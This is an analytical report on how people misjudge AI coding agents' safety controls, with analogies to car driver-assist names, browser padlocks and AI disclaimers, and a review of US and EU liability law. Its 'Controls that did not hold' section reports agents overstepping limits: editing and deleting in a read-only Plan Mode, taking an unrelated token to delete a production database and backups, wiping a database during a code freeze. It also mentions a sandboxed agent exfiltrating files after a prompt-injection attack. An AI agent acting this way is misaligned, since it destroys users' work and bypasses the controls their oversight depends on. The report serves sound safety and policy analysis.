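Anthropic has also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database. It also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. At severity 7 or above, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was higher in manual sessions at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

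These are shares of flagged sessions, and the shares among all sessions could be quite different. For example, suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of which involved serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though both modes were equally dangerous. Auto mode could have more flagged sessions if, for instance, an attempt it blocked were enough to trigger a flag. Anthropic does not explain what triggers a flag or give the number of sessions in each group.

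Users also chose their own modes, since auto mode was still optional in May and June. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves, and some, like Kunsman, do. If many do, the manual group would contain more of the work in which a mistake can reach severity 7, and would look worse for that reason alone. Other differences could make it look better. For instance, auto mode sessions may be longer, so each has more opportunity to go wrong.

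Even if the comparison were fair, a rate per session would not show whether risk compensation occurs. The two rates differ by a factor of about 2.6, so if both modes had the same flagging rate, someone who ran more than 2.6 times as many sessions after switching would cause a greater total amount of serious harm. This break-even point is much lower than the 7.8 from the tester experiment, and a programmer who went from one session to three would pass it.

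A better test would randomly assign users to a mode and count each person's harmful actions and completed work over several weeks. The August change of default was close to such a test because it reached the Pro, Max and Team plans before enterprise customers. Anthropic could compare outcomes before and after the change among users who had never chosen a mode, with enterprise accounts as a control group.

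### Controls that did not hold

Individual incidents show what people believed, though not how common misplaced reliance is. In December 2025, a Cursor user asked an agent to deal with stuck processes on a remote machine. According to the user's forum post, *Catastrophic damage and chaos IN PLAN MODE*, the agent deleted files, killed unrelated processes and damaged a code repository. Most of this happened in Plan Mode, where the agent is supposed to read and propose changes but not make them. The user had also typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING".

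A reply in the same thread called it "a critical bug in Plan Mode constraint enforcement" but asked for proof that the mode had been on. The agent itself wrote the user's detailed incident report, so the report is weak evidence of the cause. But a later thread, *Cursor edited a file while in plan mode*, confirms a known issue where the agent occasionally edits files in that mode. A reply there advises starting a fresh chat because the constraint is "more reliable at the start of a new session". The mode evidently depended at least partly on the model following instructions, since an operating system's limits do not weaken as a conversation grows longer. Users had reason to take "read-only" as a limit on what the agent could do.

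The best-known case of 2026 involved several controls at once. On 24 April, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes car-rental software. Its founder, Crane, described the loss two days later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent had been working on a test system when it found that its credentials did not match. It searched for another access token, found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups on that volume.

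Crane had relied on at least three protections. He believed the token he had created to manage web domains could do little else, but it gave full access to Railway's interface, and he says nothing warned him of this when he created it. He had counted on the backups, although Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes them. He had also written safety rules for the agent in the project's configuration. He quotes Cursor's documentation as describing "Destructive Guardrails" that "can stop" tool calls that would destroy production environments. Crane took this as a safety claim that Cursor had failed to honour, although "can stop", read literally, promises very little.

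Crane does not say which run mode was on, so it is unclear whether he had approved the command, allowed it in advance or turned prompts off. The case is not evidence about Cursor's Auto-review, which came out the following month. His account also relies on the agent's written "confession" to breaking its rules. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* advised caution about details that came from the chatbot, and reported that the data was eventually recovered.

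Crane concluded that instructions to a model are "advisory, not enforcing", and that limits belong in access tokens and in the services an agent calls. An earlier case similarly shows that declaring a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the software, does not by itself remove an agent's ability to make changes. Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* that an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a live database during a freeze in July 2025.

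A user can also misplace trust in a control without suffering any damage. *Cursor default "Auto-Run Mode" "Command Allowlist" is recklessly dangerous*, another forum post, came from a user who had assumed from the name "Command Allowlist" that the setting restricted which shell commands Cursor's agent could run. In the default mode, commands inside the sandbox ran without a prompt whether or not they were on the list. According to the reply, "the sandbox boundary is the workspace", and the user had opened the computer's entire file system as the workspace, so the sandbox kept very little out of the agent's reach. The user asked whether Cursor would keep using the name without explaining it on the settings screen.

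## How people read safety names, symbols and warnings

The Cursor user who took "Command Allowlist" for a limit on shell commands inferred a protection from the name. Names, symbols, explanations and warnings work only if a reader notices them, understands what they cover and leave out, believes them and acts on them. A reader who misjudges what a reassuring name covers may end up worse off than someone who never saw it.

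A warning helps only the users who see it, understand it, believe it and act on it, so the losses at each step multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 of 1,000 users see a warning that an automatic reviewer guarantees nothing. If half of them realise that they should turn on a sandbox, 80% of those believe the danger is real, and half of those act, 60 people end up better protected. If 600 users saw the warning, the same rates would protect only 120.

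The evidence on these steps comes from cars, browsers and chatbots, so it applies to coding agents by analogy.

### What a name implies

*What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) describes a 2018 telephone survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by car insurers. The survey asked 2,005 drivers about the names of five driver-assistance systems. All five systems could steer and control speed at the same time but needed an attentive driver. Each driver answered questions about two of the names, chosen at random. Interviewers gave the name but not the carmaker or any description, and few drivers had used such a system.

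*New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (IIHS, 2019) reports that 48% of respondents thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using Tesla's "Autopilot". No other name exceeded the 33% for Nissan's "ProPILOT Assist". The figure was 27% for Cadillac's "Super Cruise", according to InsideEVs's *IIHS: Consumers Can Overestimate Driver-Assist Like Tesla's Autopilot*, and 21% for "Traffic Jam Assist", a name used by Audi and Acura, according to Car Throttle's *Using Names Like 'Autopilot' For Assistance Systems Is Misleading, Survey Suggests*. Six per cent thought it would be safe to nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3% for the other names. About 800 people answered for each name, so the 15-point gap between Autopilot and ProPILOT Assist is unlikely to be due to chance.

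The names also led people to underestimate a system. Super Cruise was the only one of the five systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel without a warning, because it used a camera to check where they were looking. Yet fewer people thought hands-off driving was safe with Super Cruise than with Autopilot or ProPILOT Assist.

The survey captured first impressions, whereas IIHS later questioned owners, who had also seen the advertising and used the systems. In IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, Super Cruise users were the most likely to say that the system made an otherwise unsafe activity safe, and ProPILOT users were the least likely. The telephone survey had ranked those two names in the opposite order, although it asked a different question. As possible explanations, IIHS pointed to names and marketing, including commercials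 in which Super Cruise drivers clap along to a song, and to differences between the groups of owners.

A randomised experiment by Singer and Jenness (2020), *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, avoids that last problem. Ninety people drove the same Cadillac with its badges covered. Some learned to use a feature called "DriveAssist" from material that stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility, and the others "AutonoDrive" from material that stressed what it could do. Both versions gave the same basic safety information, and neither contained anything false.

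After the training, 88 of the 90 correctly said they had to watch the road and be ready to take over at any time. The two groups still differed in what they thought the car could do and in how they drove.

| Measure | DriveAssist | AutonoDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Knew the feature does not respond to vehicles at the sides | 84% | 44% |
| Knew it does not respond to vehicles behind | 89% | 69% |
| Time with both hands away from the wheel | 77% | 88% |
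| Time with feet away from the pedals | 54% | 70% |
| Said the name made the feature sound more capable than it is | 11% | 42% |

The feature was Super Cruise, which allows hands-free driving, so taking hands off the wheel showed confidence, not misuse. The groups did not differ significantly in how quickly they took the wheel back when the car returned control without notice. The name and the emphasis of the training changed together, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the name.

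Participants gave the answers in the table about vehicles at the sides and behind after a 31-mile drive, which had done little to correct them. On other questions, the drive made the more cautious DriveAssist group less accurate. Before the drive, the AutonoDrive group was more confident that the car would avoid a collision in each of the eight situations the researchers described. Afterwards the gap remained in only three, mainly because the DriveAssist group had become more confident during an uneventful drive that gave them no reason to doubt the car. The share of that group who wrongly expected the car to slow down for a tight curve rose from 27% to 62%.

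The 88 correct answers also suggest that a general acknowledgement is weak evidence of understanding. A programmer can truthfully accept responsibility for what an agent does, or agree that auto mode guarantees nothing, and still be wrong about which actions the mode stops.

### Two meanings of "convenience"

IIHS (2024) reported little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, and its president called the technology "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats." Cicchino (2024) notes in *Convenience or safety system?* that consumers sometimes take these systems for safety features.

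The raw figures seemed to support those consumers, but something else about the cars or their drivers probably explains the apparent benefit of ProPILOT Assist. Cicchino compared police-reported crash rates in 17 American states. Nissan Rogues with collision warning and automatic emergency braking ran into the vehicle in front 49% less often than Rogues without crash-avoidance features. For Rogues that also had ProPILOT Assist, the reduction was 62%. But the apparent benefit of ProPILOT Assist was just as large on slower roads, where drivers have little use for it. Better headlights are one possible explanation, because Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have them and the differences were greatest in the dark.

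These results do not prove that partial automation has no safety benefit. The records did not show whether the system was on at the time of a crash, and the cars were between five and eleven years old.

When IIHS called partial automation a convenience, it was describing the evidence. Cursor used the same word for an automatic reviewer to limit what it promised. Such reviewers have shown protection in tests, including Anthropic's August experiment, in which its reviewer blocked far more dangerous commands than human testers refused. Readers who assume that "convenience" means the same thing in both cases will therefore underrate the reviewer. If they look only at the test score, though, they may miss that the vendor has not committed to fixing cases where dangerous commands get through.

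In the car analogy, the agent is like lane centring, since both do the work while a person supervises. The reviewer is more like emergency braking, which steps in only when it detects danger. But emergency braking backs up a driver who is still responsible for braking, while the reviewer replaces the person who would have answered the prompt.

In Anthropic's data on flagged sessions, auto mode sessions contained fewer seriously harmful actions than manual ones. Cicchino's comparison of fast and slow roads also suggests a way to examine this gap. Claude Code's reviewer does not normally check file edits inside the working directory, so if auto mode sessions also contained fewer harmful edits there, differences between users or their tasks would probably explain part of the gap.

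### The padlock in the address bar

For years, browsers showed a padlock beside a web address to indicate HTTPS, the protocol that protects data travelling between the browser and the site. The padlock did not show who ran the site, and a criminal's copy of a bank's login page could also use HTTPS.

In *It builds trust with the customers*, Google researchers Von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark surveyed 1,880 Chrome users about the symbol. They found that 11% took it to mean only a secure connection. Another 59% expected a secure connection and other protections, such as a site that was safe for entering data. The remaining 30% expected other protections but not a secure connection.

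Before asking what the padlock meant, the researchers showed people a picture of an unfamiliar online shop and asked whether they would probably continue with an order. One group saw a padlock, another saw a neutral settings symbol called the "tune" icon, and a third saw no icon.

| Address bar | Would probably continue | Mentioned the padlock or its absence |
|---|---|---|
| Padlock | 74% | 44% |
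| Tune icon | 53% | 23% |
| No icon | 50% | about 26% |

The effect was concentrated among people who mentioned the padlock. Of these, 89% would continue when the padlock was present and 17% when there was no icon. Among people who did not mention it, the figures were 63% and 61%. This comparison is not fully randomised, because people sorted themselves by what they noticed or chose to write down.

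The survey probably overstates the padlock's influence on real browsing, because it asked people to think about trust. In an earlier simulated banking study that von Zezschwitz and colleagues cite, every participant entered a password even after the researchers removed the padlock and the HTTPS prefix. In another study, more people clicked on phishing links or entered passwords on phishing sites when the sites showed signs of HTTPS.

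The Google researchers recommended directing people to a panel with more detail. Among survey respondents who had noticed that the tune icon replaced the padlock, the share willing to continue rose from 21% to 78% after they saw that panel. The shop was legitimate, so the reassurance did no harm. But the panel's contents included, among other things, a statement that the connection was secure, which would also be true of many phishing sites. The survey shows that more detail can restore trust, but not that it helps people tell a safe site from a dangerous one.

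On 2 May 2023, Google announced in the Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023) that it would replace Chrome's padlock with a tune icon in Chrome 117, scheduled for that September. Thurrott, a technology news site, quotes Google as saying the new icon would make security information easier to reach while "avoiding the misunderstandings that plague the lock icon". Google argued that the misunderstanding was dangerous because most phishing sites also displayed the lock, according to iTnews Asia's *Chrome to drop lock icon showing HTTPS status*. In 2019, the FBI had told the public not to trust a site because it displayed the lock.

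Users could make the same mistake with an indicator that an agent's sandbox is on. The indicator would show that the operating system is enforcing certain limits, but a user could take it to mean that files are safe. In the Claude Cowork attack, the sandbox worked as intended while the agent sent files to an attacker through a permitted address.

### Explanations of private browsing

A written explanation can state a limit that a symbol cannot. Private browsing has long needed such an explanation because it stops the browser from keeping a history on the device but does not hide a person's activity from websites, employers or internet providers.

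Wu, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Your Secrets Are Safe*, tested how well browsers explained private browsing mode. They showed each of 460 people one of 13 texts, attributed to an imaginary browser called Onyx. Twelve came from the desktop and mobile versions of six real browsers. The thirteenth was a control text that said only that the mode "protects your privacy and keeps you safe" and that engineers had designed it carefully. Participants then predicted what would happen in 20 situations, and the researchers scored the 14 whose answers did not depend on the browser or the context.

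| Text | Average correct, out of 14 | What it said about outside observers |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome, older desktop version | 11.3 | Employer, internet provider and websites can still see activity |
| Chrome, newer desktop version | 11.1 | The same, with schools added |
| Vague control | 10.4 | Nothing |
| Brave, mobile | 10.1 | Nothing |
| Firefox, mobile | 9.9 | Blocks parts of pages that may track activity |
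| Opera, mobile | 9.9 | Nothing, under the heading "Your secrets are safe" |

Only the two Chrome texts did significantly better than the control, and they added less than one correct answer. Even that result is uncertain, because the researchers compared 12 texts with the control, and the p-values of 0.028 and 0.032 would not be significant after a strict correction for that many comparisons.

Many misconceptions remained across the whole sample. Among participants, 56% thought Google would not link searches to someone logged into a Google account, 40% thought websites could not estimate a user's location, 37% thought an employer could not track browsing on its own network, and 27% expected better protection against viruses. The researchers had told everyone to read the text and let them reopen it, so failing to notice it explains few of these misconceptions. An explanation would probably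 help less in daily use, where people can skip the page.

The results partly support naming specific limits. Firefox's desktop text said that an employer or internet provider could still know which pages a person visited. People who read the mobile text, which left this out, made significantly more mistakes about tracking by employers, internet providers and governments. But the mobile text's heading advertised "tracking protection" without the desktop version's caution, so the missing sentence may not be the whole cause. People who read Safari's short mobile text did almost as well as those who read Chrome's, even though Safari's didn't name any outside observer, but their advantage over the control was not quite statistically significant.

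Some people underestimated the mode's protection. About half did not realise that the browser would drop a downloaded file from its list of downloads. For agents, the equivalent would be a user who leaves a sandbox off because they don't realise that it also limits the programs a command starts. Explanations have to correct underestimates as well as overestimates, so they can't only play down the protection.

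### Warnings and stated accuracy

Many AI products permanently display a notice that the system can make mistakes. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review the research on such notices. They distinguish scepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong), verification (checking the answer) and reliance (letting it affect a decision), which studies often treat as the same thing. They conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed.

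In one experiment from that review, Kıyak and colleagues showed medical students the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes", and the students took ChatGPT's advice on diagnoses about as readily as students who saw no warning. In another, Spearing and colleagues used a warning that made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of specific pieces of AI-generated misinformation. Those people apparently believed the warning but did not apply it to the text they were reading.

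A warning can also reduce reliance on good advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) randomly assigned 400 people to see plain advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o or one of three modified versions, including one with a disclaimer. Participants answered each question alone, then again after seeing the advice, which was sometimes wrong. The researchers looked for appropriate reliance, meaning that participants followed the advice when it was better than their own answer and rejected it when it was worse.

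The modified versions mostly made people rely on the advice less, whether it was good or bad. Only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, and it did so for logic questions from a law school admission test but not for estimates of how many beans were in a jar. The reminder to check may have helped with the logic questions because people can look for flaws in an argument but have little to check in an estimate of beans. Each person answered only two questions of each kind, so the experiment does not show whether the benefit would last after someone had seen the disclaimer hundreds of times.

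When a warning lowers a user's trust in an agent, the effect on safety depends on how the user responds. Adding a sandbox helps, but going back to approving each command by hand will let more dangerous commands through if the user checks them as poorly as Anthropic's average tester.

Some researchers worry that a disclaimer can increase trust by making a company or its system look honest. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) reports comments consistent with this worry from an exploratory survey of 52 people. One person said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits. The survey's ratings do not establish that disclaimers increase trust. On a five-point scale, people rated a disclaimer's influence at 3.40 when it appeared in bold at the end of a text and 3.12 when there was no disclaimer, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 3.12 rating also casts doubt on the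 measure, because a disclaimer that nobody saw should have had no influence.

Telling people where a system tends to fail looks more promising than giving a general warning. Blanchard and colleagues cite work by Cabrera and colleagues, who gave people descriptions of an AI system's typical mistakes in three kinds of task. The descriptions improved both error detection and appropriate reliance, though Blanchard and colleagues caution that such evidence is still limited. "Does not guarantee safety" is a general warning. Anthropic gives a more specific one when it says that its reviewer can lose a limit when Claude Code condenses a long session, and it offers a deny rule as a remedy.

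Accuracy figures can affect reliance too. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in its background section in which people relied more on a computer system when the researchers described it as more accurate. Anthropic could accurately describe auto mode by the 720 prompt-injection attempts that all failed or by the 17% of real oversteps that its March version missed, and readers' trust would probably differ depending on which figure they saw.

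Jones and colleagues' own experiments tested how people respond to accuracy they experience rather than accuracy they are told about. Participants answered difficult questions, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant that was always right, always wrong or right half the time on the questions used to build its track record. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%. People started with high trust and lowered it only when they saw evidence of errors.

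The questions were hard to judge without help. In a preliminary test, students choosing between two answers got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing. A programmer can often recognise a dangerous command if she reads it. But she can't learn an automatic reviewer's miss rate from everyday use, so a published figure is one of the few things that could correct her estimate.

### What carries over to coding agents

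Developers start with an advantage over most of the people in these studies. They know what a force push does, whereas a new driver may not know what a car's sensors can detect. They can also read a configuration file or test a rule on a harmless command.

General expertise is not enough to know what a particular feature covers. In the private-browsing experiment, participants with a technical background averaged only about half a correct answer more than the others out of 14 questions, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only about 50 participants had that background, so the experiment could have missed a modest advantage. A developer's knowledge can also go out of date, as it did when Anthropic changed its reviewer's rule on pushes to the default branch.

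Defaults weaken the analogy with cars more. Drivers have to switch on partial automation each time they want it, so they at least choose it by name. A Claude Code user can start in auto mode by default without ever reading its name. A better name would change little for that user, just as the padlock made almost no difference to shoppers who did not mention it. The actions that the default mode blocks matter more to that user than how Anthropic describes the mode.

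Names matter more when users compare modes in a menu, or when an approval prompt offers to turn on auto mode for the rest of the session. A vendor could test names by giving groups of developers the same mode under different ones, such as "auto", "Auto-review" and "Assisted permissions", and asking which commands on a list the mode would stop. To detect a gap as large as the one between Autopilot and ProPILOT Assist, the vendor would need about 170 developers for each name. It should then ask again after they have worked in the mode for a few weeks, because Singer and Jenness's drivers gave less accurate answers to some questions after using the car.

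## What a disclaimer does in law

A vendor's disclaimer is evidence of what the vendor told people, but it does not by itself settle who pays when a user misreads a safety feature's name or warning and suffers a loss. Its weight depends on who brings the claim and on what grounds. It protects a vendor best in a contract with another business. It is weaker against a charge of misleading advertising, and an injured stranger never agreed to it. No court in the United States or the European Union has ruled on a disclaimer for an agent's approval controls. The closest guides are general consumer and product law and the cases over Tesla's driver-assistance software.

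### The American test for deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC (1983) set out its test for deception in a policy statement, which it restated in the Federal Register (2016). A claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. The FTC does not have to prove that anyone was misled.

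The FTC judges an advertisement by its overall "net impression". Accurate text may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. Fine print and routine disclaimers can fail for the same reason. If a claim has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. In later advice to advertisers, the FTC wrote that consumers "don't have to hunt for" a clear and conspicuous disclosure.

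Anthropic's August announcement makes its safety claim in the subheading and puts its disclaimer in the last paragraph, which is the layout the policy warns about. But the disclaimer's position matters only if the main claim misleads without it, and Anthropic's reviewer did block more dangerous commands than the testers refused. To show deception, the commission would need to argue that reasonable readers came away believing something false, such as that auto mode also outperforms a careful expert.

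The outcome could depend on who those readers are. When a claim is aimed at a particular group, the commission judges it by what that group knows, so it would read an advertisement to doctors as a doctor would. Anthropic could argue that its readers are programmers, who may know that a classifier makes mistakes. That argument became harder to make in October, when Anthropic extended auto mode to most of its other apps and told their users that "risky ones are blocked". The policy also requires qualifying statements to be understandable, and "not a security boundary" may mean little to someone who uses an agent to sort email.

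Materiality would be easier to show, because the commission presumes that express claims and safety claims are material. It is more reluctant to act when a product is cheap, people buy it often, and they can easily judge it for themselves, since a seller who misleads them loses repeat business. Users can't easily judge an automatic reviewer for themselves if it misses a dangerous call only once in tens of thousands.

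### The 2026 inquiries

The FTC is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, but nobody outside the agency knows whether it will bring a case. It opened the inquiry in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, and on 14 October it sent each company a civil investigative demand, a compulsory request for evidence. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The request for marketing materials is the most relevant to how vendors describe approval controls, but none of the reported categories is specific to those controls.

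On 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reports that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, and that Anthropic expected possible "significant costs and model design changes".

The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, rejected the idea that agents "break loose" on their own and suggested that liability would fall on the developers or users who instruct them, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. He also asked whether an innocent user should be held responsible for a result that nobody foresaw. A user who left an automatic reviewer on and trusted it could be in that position.

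Individuals cannot sue under the FTC Act, but states have their own consumer protection laws. On the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under these laws, alleging that it had misled users about the safety of its chatbot. The case concerns the chatbot, not the controls on a coding agent.

### Why a warning may not excuse a design

American product liability is mostly state law. Many courts draw on the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a nonbinding 1998 summary by the American Law Institute. It distinguishes two claims that a disclaimer affects differently. A product has inadequate warnings if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk. It has a defective design if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe.

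A disclaimer partly answers the first claim. Users who read "does not guarantee safety" learn that failures happen but not which ones, so an injured user could argue that the vendor should have been more specific or put the warning where people would see it. A user who never read any warning may have trouble showing that better wording would have changed anything, unless the complaint is about where the warning appeared.

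A disclaimer is a much weaker defense against the second claim. Under the Restatement, a warning is no substitute for a reasonably safe design, because people miss warnings, forget them and lose concentration. A manufacturer that can reasonably put a guard on a saw, for example, cannot just put a warning sticker on it instead.

Suppose an automatic reviewer lets an agent delete files outside a user's project. The user might argue that the vendor could have turned on a sandbox by default, or always asked before such a deletion. The vendor could reply that extra prompts drive people to switch off every check. Anthropic's August experiment, in which testers approved 86% of dangerous commands, would support that reply. But the same figure would make it hard for Anthropic to argue that it had expected users to catch the reviewer's mistakes.

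Before reaching that argument, a court would have to decide whether the agent is a product at all. The Restatement defines a product mainly as tangible property. If a court treats software as a service, the injured person usually has to prove negligence and cannot rely on the stricter rules for defective products. In an early ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a chatbot and a teenager's suicide, a federal trial court in Florida let product claims about the app's design proceed, but not claims about the ideas it expressed. Anthropic told investors that the question remains open for AI systems, according to *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026).

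The kind of loss also matters, because American courts generally leave purely financial losses to contract law and disagree about whether lost data counts as damaged property. Most of the harm a coding agent can do is to data, accounts and money, so many users would have to rely on a contract the vendor wrote.

### Tesla's names and the Florida verdict

Tesla answered complaints about the names of its driver-assistance software mainly by saying that it had told drivers the software needed their attention. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses carmakers and dealers, argued in a formal accusation that this disclaimer contradicted the names and did not cure the violation.

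On 16 December 2025, the California DMV adopted an administrative law judge's decision that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). The judge had recommended suspending Tesla's licence to sell cars for 30 days, but the department first gave the company time to change its marketing. Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in the state and had already changed the other name to make clear that a driver must supervise. These changes were enough to avoid the suspension, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (17 February 2026).

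The department did not have to connect the names to any crash, but a Florida jury had to decide what caused one. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo. McGee testified that he had trusted the car to warn him and brake if something was in the way.

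Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025) reported that Tesla argued McGee was entirely at fault because he was distracted. Tesla also pointed out that his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control. The jury considered claims of defective design and failure to warn, and put 33% of the responsibility on Tesla. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reported that the jury awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against the company. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to set the verdict aside.

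Tesla's appeal is pending before the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the company's conduct was not reprehensible enough to deserve punishment when the jury held the driver mainly responsible. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the judgment or cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Three times the $42.6 million in compensation would be about $128 million.

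The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups object to what they see as a new duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. If such a duty exists, a plaintiff could call an agent defective for running without a sandbox even if most competing agents also lacked one.

The verdict shows that instructions to stay attentive may not protect a vendor from liability when people foreseeably ignore them. It does not show how much the name "Autopilot" contributed, and a jury's findings do not bind other courts. The victims were bystanders who had never accepted Tesla's terms. An agent's user who sues over their own loss has a weaker case, because their carelessness counts against them. If a jury assigned that user 67% of the fault, the same share McGee was assigned, the user would recover a third of the loss in some states and nothing in many others.

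### The new European rules on defective products

EU legislation has settled part of what American courts are still working out. Directive 2024/2853 makes manufacturers liable for defective products, expressly including software, without proof of negligence. Its recitals, which explain the articles, extend this to AI systems and cloud-based software. The directive excludes free and open-source software that nobody develops or supplies commercially.

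The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Earlier products stay under the 1985 rules. Vendors update their agents constantly, so courts will have to decide when an updated agent counts as a new product.

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider the product's presentation, including its labels and instructions, so a vendor's claims and disclaimers both affect what people are entitled to expect. The court must also consider reasonably foreseeable use, which, according to the recitals, includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. A user who stops checking a reviewer that nearly always works could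 argue that this lapse was foreseeable too. Under the recitals, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

If the very purpose of a product is to prevent damage, Article 7 requires the court to consider, among other factors, any failure to fulfil that purpose. A vendor that calls its reviewer a convenience could argue that this factor doesn't apply, either because the reviewer exists to save interruptions or because the product is the whole agent, whose purpose is to write code. Advertising the reviewer's ability to catch dangerous commands would weaken the first argument.

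A vendor cannot escape this liability through its terms of service, because Article 15 bars any contract term that excludes or limits it towards the injured person. A court can still reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was also at fault.

The larger gap is that the directive lets only natural persons claim, and only for certain kinds of damage. The table covers cases in which the agent was defective and the defect caused the loss.

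| Loss | Compensation under the directive |
|---|---|
| Injury to a person | Yes |
| Family photos deleted from a home computer | Yes, unless the owner can restore them at no cost |
| Physical damage to a laptop used for work and private life | Yes |
| Deleted source code that a freelancer uses for work | No |
| A leaked password or other breach of privacy | Not by itself |

A company like PocketOS, which lost its production database to an agent, would have no claim under the directive, because it is a business and because the data was for professional use. The directive therefore protects home users best, although most recorded damage by coding agents has been to people's work.

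### Automation bias in the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act addresses overreliance before anyone suffers harm. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, override their output and stop them. Those people must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output.

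Given Parasuraman and Manzey's findings on instructions, a reminder from the provider would be a weak remedy on its own. But Article 14 also calls for oversight measures built into the system where technically feasible.

Most coding agents fall outside Article 14, which applies to high-risk systems. These are mainly systems for listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring, education and law enforcement, and safety components in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent sold to rank job applicants would normally qualify, but editing code and running commands would not by themselves make a general agent high-risk.

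The high-risk duties were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to regulated products a year later. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

### Consumers and business customers

Product liability law does not cover many of the losses that agents cause, so the contract often matters most. The law protects consumers from contract terms more than it protects businesses. Under the EU's Directive 2019/770, digital services sold to consumers must have the qualities that people can reasonably expect, taking into account the seller's advertising. A seller can depart from that standard only if it specifically tells the consumer about the difference and the consumer expressly and separately accepts it when making the contract. A warning box in the documentation would not meet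 that requirement. The usual remedies are a repair, a lower price or an end to the contract, while national law governs damages.

In the United States, the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that nearly every state has adopted, lets sellers of goods disclaim implied promises of quality if they do so conspicuously. But if a seller makes an express promise and the disclaimer cannot reasonably be reconciled with it, the promise stands. Anthropic's statement that its reviewer is "designed to never approve" sending secrets to outsiders might count as an express promise, though a court could read it as describing a design goal. Courts disagree about whether the Code covers software that people use online.

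Under the code, limiting damages for injuries from consumer goods is presumed unfair, but limiting damages for commercial losses is not. Businesses can therefore agree to carry much of the risk themselves. Anthropic has separate terms for individual plans, which include Claude Code, and for commercial customers. Its agreement with schools makes them responsible for deciding where the model's output needs human review. However, the name of a plan does not determine the user's legal status. In the EU, a freelancer who uses an individual plan for paid work may not count as a consumer.

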